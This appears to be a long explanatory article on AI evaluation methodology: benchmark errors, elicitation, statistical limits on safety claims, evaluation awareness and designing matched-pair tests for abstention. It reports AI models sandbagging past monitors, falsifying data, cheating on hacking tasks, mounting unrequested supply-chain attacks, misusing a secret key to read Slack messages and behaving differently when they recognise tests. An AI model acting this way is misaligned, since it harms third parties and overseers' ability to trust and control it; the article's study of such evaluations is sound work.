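Faults in the test can also make a model look incapable, as they did with the broken tasks in SWE-bench. They are especially easy to miss in a very hard benchmark, because few people can check the answers and low scores are expected. For example, according to a May 2026 notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a set of advanced mathematics problems, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

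The final count of problems with errors was higher, at 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the corrected version of 12 June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, it fixed 12 and removed seven. If the old grader would have rejected correct answers to all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4, and a reader might have concluded that the other 38% was beyond AI.

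Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors had therefore distorted claims about what models can't solve more than they distorted comparisons between models. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, missing only one problem. Astra is also a newer and stronger model, so the correction doesn't explain the whole rise. OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, which is a reason to confirm the result on problems the company has never seen.

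Even when a problem is sound, a model that can solve it may fail if the test's limits are too tight. Epoch AI's harness makes a model submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and gives no credit if the submitted code takes more than 30 seconds to run. A model with a correct but slow method would score zero, the same as a model with no method.

### How to look for a hidden ability

The cases above suggest an order for elicitation, the search for a model's best performance, starting with the cheapest checks.

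1. Confirm that the task can be passed. Run a known correct solution through the harness and the grader, within the same limits on time and tokens. This would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles.
2. Read the failed attempts. Separate wrong reasoning from refusals, answers cut short, formatting errors and lost information. OpenAI found the discarded reasoning by looking closely at what Sol was doing.
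3. Remove demands that aren't part of the ability. If the question is whether a model knows how to solve Tower of Hanoi, let it answer with a program. If the question is whether it can carry out 255 steps without a mistake, keep the list of moves.
4. Use the settings that the developer recommends for ordinary use, especially for memory, and try several levels of reasoning effort. More is not always better, as Astra's 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with none suggest.
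5. Vary the approach. Reword the prompt, add worked examples, split the task into stages, make more attempts, and provide tools if users would have them.
6. If the stakes justify the cost, train the model further on similar tasks.
7. Take the set-up that worked best and score it on new tasks. The harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game did nothing for it on another.

At some point, help supplies an ability instead of revealing one the model already has. If a harness contains the winning strategy for a game, a win shows mainly that the harness's author has solved the game. Noqta reports a rule from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, that excludes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from the leaderboard but allows general settings open to every customer. A tester interested in practical usefulness can allow more help, since a company may be happy to write its own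 custom harness.

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. They should set a budget in advance, based on how much effort the people the claim concerns could plausibly make. A hobbyist might try a few prompts over a weekend, while a company could work for months. Testers can reasonably stop before using up the budget if several different kinds of change have made no difference beyond chance. The variety matters because someone who had tried 50 new prompts on Sol while the harness kept deleting its reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had reached its limit.

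A model may also perform below its ability when tested, for reasons that better prompts and settings don't remove.

### Stating a claim of inability

A defensible claim has to give the conditions along with the result. Here is how one of the Apple findings might look.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | DeepSeek-R1, in tests published in June 2025 |
| Task and standard of success | Write a complete list of legal moves that solves Tower of Hanoi with nine disks |
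| Evidence that success was possible | The shortest solution has 511 moves, or about 5,100 tokens |
| Conditions | Up to 64,000 tokens, no tools, usual randomness |
| Attempts and result | About 25 attempts, with accuracy near zero |
| Elicitation | A run without randomness, which did worse; no further training |

The number of attempts and the test conditions both limit how strong the claim can be. If all 25 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%, which may be enough for someone who can check each list automatically and try again. If someone later gets correct lists from DeepSeek-R1 with a new prompt, the original result still holds for the old prompt, but the claim that the model cannot do the task is wrong.

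## What can a safety evaluation rule out?

Developers often cite a model's failed attempts at dangerous tasks as evidence that it is safe to release. They use this evidence to support two kinds of claim. A capability claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. A behaviour claim is that the model won't do something dangerous even if it could, such as attacking a system it wasn't asked to work on.

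Capability claims and behaviour claims need different tests. For a capability claim, testers have to try hard to make the model succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this an "inability" argument and published a template for one in November 2024. For a behaviour claim, testers put the model in situations like those it will encounter in use and observe what it does.

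It is hard to test whether a model can do something separately from whether it will. A model that fails a capability test may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could do this without alerting monitors built to catch it. That doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it makes a low score harder to trust. A model may also leave a system alone only because it doesn't know how to break in, in which case a more skilled version may break in.

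### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in advance and ties safeguards to them. The highest threshold for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets it if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them
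- devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal

OpenAI needs evidence for only one of these to show that a model meets the threshold, but has to rule out both to show that it doesn't. The words "many" and "hardened" also leave room for judgement.

In 2026, OpenAI gave three different answers about whether its models had Critical cyber capabilities. When it launched GPT-5.6, it said the models did not reach the Critical threshold, because in testing they couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra meets the threshold.

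"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has a capability. Astra's early results were too strong for OpenAI to say confidently that the model lacked the capability, but OpenAI was still testing and wasn't ready to say that the model had it. That uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. If it had waited for proof, that work could have continued for another 25 days. Anthropic had taken the same approach in 2025. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons at a level it calls ASL-3, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level.

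OpenAI based its final answer on successful attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During those tests, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

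A report of what testers saw can easily turn into a claim about what a model can't do. The summary of Astra's system card says OpenAI has "not seen evidence" that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A later passage says current evaluations indicate Astra "is not able" to do so. To judge this stronger claim, a reader would want to know how hard the testers tried. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, calls the claim unjustified.

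The text of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons used to describe a model that helps moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company documents. It now describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But a model that greatly helped such a team but couldn't replace a leading specialist could have met the old description and would not meet the new one. A model rated below CB-2 may therefore still give dangerous help.

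### When the tests run out

Capability tests are most useful for ruling something out when models clearly fail them. As models improve, developers have to rely more on judgement. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post, describes how this happened when Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its next safety level, ASL-4. In one test, the threshold was making a program run 100 times faster, and the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness. According to the post, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions to decide that Opus 4.6 stayed below ASL-4 for autonomy.

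Anthropic has since put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. This is more honest about borderline cases but gives outsiders less to check. Trials with people can also be inconclusive. The novice biology trial, for example, couldn't rule out either a doubling of success rates or a small fall.

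Outside testers can be surprised too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without planting a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. With 95% confidence, its true success rate under those conditions is therefore at least 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. GPT-6 Astra also solved every run it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which fits OpenAI's earlier judgement that Sol was below Critical.

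The network was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching for intruders, one of the Windows protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So the result doesn't show that these models can break into any hardened organisation. But AISI also warned that larger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could improve the results, so a success sets only a minimum for what a model can do.

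Average success is the wrong figure for ruling out an ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% across ten long attack scenarios. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, which matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### What a clean record allows

Behaviour claims often rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. The 95% limit on a model's success rate after n failed attempts, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also applies to its failure rate after n clean runs, provided that the runs are independent. Because 0.05 is about e⁻³, the limit for large n is close to

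3 ÷ n

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In a million uses, that would be 10,000 failures.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a developer needs three million runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million uses.

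A safety evaluation with too few runs can miss rare behavior. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether models would falsify data in a simulated research task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, as it did Sol, the chance of seeing no falsified data would have been 0.9983¹⁰⁰, or 84%.

Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate with that prompt is at most about 150 in a million.

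The rule assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of them, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks with Astra and used an automated monitor to check for misbehaviour. The monitor found no action that seemed to be part of a broader harmful plan. The upper limit would be about 55 such actions in a million tasks if the monitor caught all of them, or about 110 if it caught half.

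### Related runs

Repeating the same test adds less evidence than running a new one, because whatever kept the model from failing the first time will often do so again. Testers can estimate how many independent runs their results are worth. If each scenario has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, the effective number is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose that 300 clean runs come from 10 scenarios with 30 runs each. If the correlation between runs within each scenario is only 0.1, they are worth about 77 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.8%. If all 30 runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the tester has only ten observations, and the limit is 26%. Results clustered much like this in the Oxford medical trial, where usually either all ten simulated patients made the right choice or none did.

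No formula can correct for unrepresentative conditions, as one can for correlation. The 3/n limit applies only to uses that resemble the test, and small differences can matter a great deal. In an early version of an AISI test of Astra, the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and Astra acted outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI changed the instructions to forbid internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A developer who ran only the stricter version, 100 times, would have had a 67% chance of seeing no out-of-scope actions.

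### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

Testers can sometimes learn about rare failures without observing any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each prompt, the probability that the model produces a harmful answer. When the harmful answer is a specific text, the tester can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. For broader kinds of behaviour, the tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

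The tester then looks at the most dangerous prompts, the extreme end of the distribution. The worst prompt found so far gets worse as the tester tries more. If it does so at a steady pace, the tester can extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers.

| Prompts | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |
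| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures, and the 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. According to the forecast, some prompt among a million is likely to be a thousand times as dangerous as the worst one in the test. A developer could use the forecast to judge whether a model that looks safe in a small trial will stay safe with millions of users.

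The researchers checked their forecasts against results from up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to make the forecasts. This is good evidence that the trend can hold over that range. But the forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones. If users start asking for something new, or attackers search deliberately for the worst prompt, the trend may no longer apply. Testers also have to name the harmful behaviour beforehand.

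### Two tests that disagree about Astra

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, and their results suggest opposite conclusions. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and placed a honeypot, a target they were forbidden to attack, nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

AISI used simulations to study supply-chain attacks, which target the open-source software that other programs depend on. Astra completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The safeguards that normally block such attacks were off in both tests.

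If AISI ran each model 100 times, the 95% intervals would be about 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 13% for Sol. Chance would be unlikely to produce a difference that large. GPT-5.5 could still have a true rate of 3% despite its clean record, so its rate might not differ from Sol's.

AISI's results with known counts allow more exact intervals. The last row comes from *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's final report. That row covers only some of the scenarios, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

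| Astra's instructions | Runs with out-of-scope actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access not mentioned (early version) | 60 of 499 (12.0%) | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Internet access more clearly forbidden (early version) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Internet access restricted (final report, selected scenarios) | 4 of 49 (8.2%) | 3.2% to 19.2% |

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement.

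One possible reason for the reversal is that Sol was willing to attack but unable to finish. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, such as inventing a false identity and winning a developer's trust. But AISI found that Astra also had the higher rate of unsanctioned actions in general, so skill at finishing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's training may also have taught Astra to avoid targets like the honeypot but not others. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the honeypot test, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

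OpenAI cautions that the zero comes from two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and provides limited evidence about other tasks. Someone who had seen only the honeypot figures would have expected Astra to do better than Sol on AISI's test, but Astra did several times worse.

AISI has also measured cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and that every model AISI tested cheated at least sometimes. If AISI gave each model 200 runs, the margin of error on the 4.8-point difference would be about 6 points, so the ranking of these two could be chance, though the finding that every tested model cheated doesn't depend on such small differences.

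### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI compares a result from such a test to a contaminated benchmark score, because either may fail to reflect what the model would do elsewhere. Apollo looked for signs of this recognition in the reasoning that models write before they act. At the second-highest effort setting, mentions of being evaluated appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, they appeared in 50.6% of Astra's. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

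If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, the measured failure rate is

a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 20,000 clean runs. Only the other 10,000 are informative, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate modestly, from 0.015% to 0.03%. If the model recognises 99% of the runs, only 200 are informative, and the limit is 1.5%, a hundred times the original figure. The situations that most tempt a model to misbehave may also look most like tests, which would make the runs it doesn't recognise the least useful.

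Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, as OpenAI tried to do by replaying employees' tasks. When a judge model had to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

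OpenAI then checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. In the full set, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. In one of these cases, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, though the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra was still flagged about 57% fewer times than Sol.

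However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. Counting mentions of a test therefore gives a minimum for how often a model recognises one, and that minimum may become less informative as models improve.

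Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results.

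A model can be wrong about being in a simulation, though. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models live internet access and tested them on simulated networks over 122 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model called them "personas" and said they were simulated. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during the same runs. AISI had told the models which networks they could attack but had not explained how they could use the internet, so unclear instructions may have contributed.

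Incidents like these have changed at least one developer's conclusions. Anthropic assessed the overall risk from Claude Opus 5's alignment as very low in that model's system card. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports increased uncertainty because of what models had done during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how closely dozens of models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the amount of computing used to train them. Many benchmarks correlated strongly with both.

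A correlation of 0.9, for example, means that differences in general capability account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then train a larger model, change nothing about safety and still announce a better safety score. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as progress on safety. They propose that safety research pursue goals that measurements can distinguish from general capability.

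A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate strongly with capability, because some kinds of safety depend on capability. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, and patients benefit whatever the cause. A rule that counted only goals separable from capability as safety research would leave out such improvements. The benchmark may also identify a capable model that behaves unusually badly. But the correlation does undermine the claim that a higher score came from work on safety. To support that claim, a developer would have to compare models of similar capability, or the same model before and after the safety work.

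Desai and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 53 models found a link between the bias benchmark BBQ and reasoning ability, as *Safetywashing* would predict. But it also found near-zero correlations among many safety benchmarks, which would be unlikely if general capability drove them all.

In the supply-chain attacks that AISI studied, by contrast, more capable models had higher rates of completed attacks: zero for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but making a model more capable isn't enough to pass a test like this.

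### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can also find a fault serious enough to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Punto Informatico's Italian news article *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of unrequested attack that AISI had found in the earlier model.

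Evidence of a fault is easier to draw conclusions from than a clean record. Testers need only a few clear, reproducible cases to establish that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions, not three million runs or a perfectly realistic simulation.

Developers still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because tests can't determine that. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI found 60 out-of-scope cases in 499 runs, according to the model's system card. OpenAI relied on further safeguards, including monitors that can stop the model while it works. It decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

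## How do you build a test that a model lacking the capability would fail?

Most benchmarks cover a whole subject, so a model can lack one ability and lose only a point or two. A tester can write a smaller test for that ability and, before running it, work out how a model without the ability would score. If a model with the ability would score about the same, the test needs changing.

Suppose the ability is noticing that a task can't be done because a necessary fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that names a dose must have invented a weight. An ordinary medical exam probably wouldn't reveal this habit, because its questions usually supply the necessary facts.

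### Define the failure

"Handles uncertainty well" is too vague to test, so a usable definition has to cover two kinds of task. The model solves tasks that include every necessary fact, and when a fact is missing, it says which one and doesn't give a final answer. A model that answers both kinds, or declines both, lacks the ability.

The tester also has to decide in advance how to treat borderline responses. For example, a model may pick a plausible value for the missing fact, state its assumption and calculate an answer. That could help in a rough budget but be dangerous in a prescription. Kirichenko and colleagues use a loose definition of abstention that includes expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. A stricter rule suits the dog's prescription better. Under that rule, a response passes only if it names the missing fact and gives no single figure as the answer.

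### List the shortcuts

Next, the tester lists the ways to score well without the ability. A model could

- decline every task
- decline tasks that are short, contain few numbers or mention something irrelevant
- decline tasks that look difficult
- recognise a published problem and see that somebody has changed the wording

A model that answers every task can also score well if most of the tasks are complete. On a test with 90 complete tasks and 10 incomplete ones, it can score 90% without ever noticing a missing fact.

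### Write the items in matched pairs

The tester pairs each solvable task with another that differs only in the feature a model needs the capability to detect. For example, suppose a lorry carries 12 pallets, and each pallet holds 40 boxes. The tester adds one of two facts and one of two questions to this scenario.

| Fact given | "What do the boxes weigh in total?" | "What do the boxes cost in total?" |
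|---|---|---|
| Each box weighs 6 kg | 2,880 kg | The price of a box is missing |
| Each box costs £6 | The weight of a box is missing | £2,880 |

Each column is a matched pair of tasks with the same question but different facts. The tester replaces the necessary fact instead of deleting it, so both versions contain the same numbers and are about the same length. Every sentence appears equally often in complete and incomplete tasks, so a model that saw only the fact or only the question couldn't tell which tasks to decline.

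The arithmetic is deliberately easy. If a model couldn't do the multiplication, we couldn't tell from its failure on the complete task whether it notices missing facts.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. They call an item's edited versions its contrast set. One item correctly states that two similar-looking chow dogs are face to face in a picture, and an edit changes "chow dogs" to "cats", making the statement false. On the dataset that includes this item, a model called LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items. It got the original and every edited version right in only 30.1% of the sets.

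The 30.1% score for whole sets is close to what independent mistakes would produce. There were about two edited items for each original, so a model that made its mistakes independently would get about 0.764 × 0.611², or 29%, of whole sets right. Scores for whole sets are lower than scores for single items unless the model's results within a set are closely related, so comparing the two directly makes little sense.

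To check whether the edited items were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues took the tests for four of the datasets themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items, a smaller drop than the models had on most datasets. They also recommend writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the test may reflect that model's quirks. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

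Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offer a way to plan such tests, called CheckList. The tester draws a grid with abilities as rows and three kinds of test as columns:

- a minimum functionality test uses many simple examples of one behaviour
- an invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another
- a directional test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way

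Templates with blanks for names, verbs and objects produce hundreds of examples. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on two models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. On the usual benchmark, BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3%. Nobody could have predicted from these scores how differently the models would handle one template, which paired a question about someone's life before becoming, say, an agent with one about the same person's life after becoming an agent. BERT wrongly treated the two questions as the same every time, and RoBERTa never did.

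Testers can also alter published problems, which saves work because somebody has already checked the answers. But the model may have memorized the original. Suppose a tester takes the GSM8K problem about the farmer's milk and removes the price per gallon. A model that still answers $616 was almost certainly trained on the problem. That is evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show whether the model would detect a missing price in a new problem. To make memorization less useful, the tester can change the names and numbers in both the original and the altered version.

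Multiple-choice questions allow an even closer match. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives models a science question with one right option, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. The twin keeps the same question but replaces the right option with another wrong one, so the correct response is to abstain. But this tests whether a model can tell that no option is right, which is different from noticing that a question lacks a fact.

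### Give credit only for whole pairs

The table shows how simple strategies would score on the lorry tasks, assuming that half the tasks are complete, the model makes no arithmetic mistakes and the grader marks any refusal of an incomplete task as correct.

| Strategy | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 50% | 0% |
| Always decline | 50% | 0% |
| Decline half of the tasks at random | 50% | 25% |
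| Notice 60% of missing facts and never decline a complete task | 80% | 60% |

Always answering and always declining each get one item right in every pair but never both.

Random declining does better. If the model declines each task with probability x, its chance of getting both halves of a pair right is

(1 − x) × x

This is highest when x is one half, giving 25%. The failing score should therefore be well above 25%.

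The pair score alone doesn't show why a model failed, so the tester should also report the two kinds of error. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* calls them false commitment (choosing an option when none is right) and false abstention (declining when a right option is available). A model with many false commitments needs different treatment from one with many false abstentions, even if their pair scores are the same.

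### Add controls and check the grader

One useful control is to tell the model both that each box weighs 6 kg and that it costs £6. The task is then solvable but still contains an irrelevant fact. A model that declines it may have declined the incomplete tasks only because they mentioned something irrelevant.

Another control is to ask the model directly whether the task contains all the information needed to solve it, which separates noticing the problem from acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable, but often don't say when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores detection and abstention separately. If a model spots the missing weight when asked directly but otherwise invents one,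 it has the ability but doesn't use it, and better instructions may help. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, without causing many more false abstentions.

A program can easily grade the complete tasks by comparing the number with the right answer, but a person or another model has to judge the responses to incomplete tasks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) shows why the judge should check that the response names the right fact. In its example, a model correctly declines a mathematics problem with an undefined variable, but asks for information that isn't needed. A grader that accepted any refusal would pass this response.

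Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model as a judge, and its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. Suppose a similar judge graded the incomplete lorry tasks and was wrong on 12% of good responses and 12% of bad ones. A perfect model would pass 88% of pairs instead of 100%, and a model that always answered would pass 12% instead of 0%. The tester can find such errors by writing sample responses of every kind, including borderline ones, and running them through the grader.

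A program can replace the judge if the model uses a fixed phrase. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), for example, trains a model to write exactly "I don't know". But the phrase doesn't show whether the model noticed the missing fact or merely found the task difficult.

### Fix the number of pairs and the failing score

If the tester writes 200 pairs, a pair score of 50% has a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points by the usual formula.

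The margin is larger if the pairs are related. The lorry scenario provides two pairs, so 200 pairs need only 100 scenarios, and a model that gets one pair right will probably get the other right too. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 200 pairs give about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the margin rises to 8.5 points. Templates can make this much worse, because hundreds of examples may test the same thing.

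The tester then decides what the scores will mean:

- below 40%, the model lacks the ability under these conditions
- from 40% to 70%, the model has it but is unreliable
- above 70%, the model has it for tasks like these

A model that declines at random would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring at least 40% on 200 such pairs, but about a one-in-ten chance on only 20 independent pairs. A model with a true score of 80% would rarely fall below 70% on the 200-pair test.

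These limits suit the example, but other uses need stricter ones. A pharmacy might accept no more than one invented weight in a thousand prescriptions. A test of 200 pairs can't show that a model meets that limit, because even a perfect result would leave a failure rate of up to 1.5% plausible. The tester should choose the limits before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find one afterwards that supports the hoped-for conclusion.

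### Try the test on systems you understand

Before testing the model of interest, the tester should run the test on systems that certainly lack the ability. Simple programs are good for this because the tester knows exactly what they do. For example, a program that multiplies all the numbers in the text would answer 2,880 to every lorry task and get no pairs right, as intended.

Another program could look for the question's main verb in the facts, such as "weigh" in "What do the boxes weigh in total?", and decline to answer if it isn't there. It would get every pair right without understanding anything about boxes, so the test as written has a serious flaw.

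The tester can fix this by stating some facts in other words, such as "Each is a 6 kg box". Some incomplete tasks can also mention a weight that doesn't help, such as the weight of the empty lorry. If every pair contains at least one of these changes, the program's score falls to zero.

Systems that have the ability should also pass the test, and the obvious way to check this is to give it to people. If careful people get only 75% of pairs right, many of the items are probably unclear, and a model that scored 65% might be doing nearly as well as anyone could.

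A tester can check the test by comparing two versions of a system that differ mainly in the ability being tested. For example, the tester could run the same model twice, once told to answer every question and once told to check for missing facts first. If the scores hardly differ, either the model doesn't follow the instructions or the test doesn't measure the intended ability. Comparing a weak model with a strong one is less informative, because almost any difficult test will separate them.

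### Grade the difficulty

A model might detect that a weight is missing from a three-sentence task but not from a 40-page contract. Items of graded difficulty can show at what level the model starts to fail. QuestBench, for example, pairs solvable school mathematics problems with versions that lack information, and varies the number of steps needed to solve them, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

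The number of steps is only one source of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. Unguessability, a separate measure, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

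The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a set of ratings, which GPT-4o's matched closely (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect). The ratings showed that some benchmarks test more than their makers intended. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on many other abilities.

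Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models and estimated each model's level on all 18 scales, which together form its ability profile. To estimate knowledge of natural science, for instance, they took the questions at each level of that scale and left out any that made a higher demand on another scale. A model that fails a question with a science level of 3 and a reasoning level of 5 may have been let down by its reasoning. They calculated the success rate at each level and fitted a curve of this kind:

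success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − θ)))

Here d is the level of demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and θ is the model's ability, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. If k were 1, the model would answer 79% of questions correctly at level 3 and 33% at level 5. Adding more level-5 questions would lower its average score but leave its ability at about 4.3.

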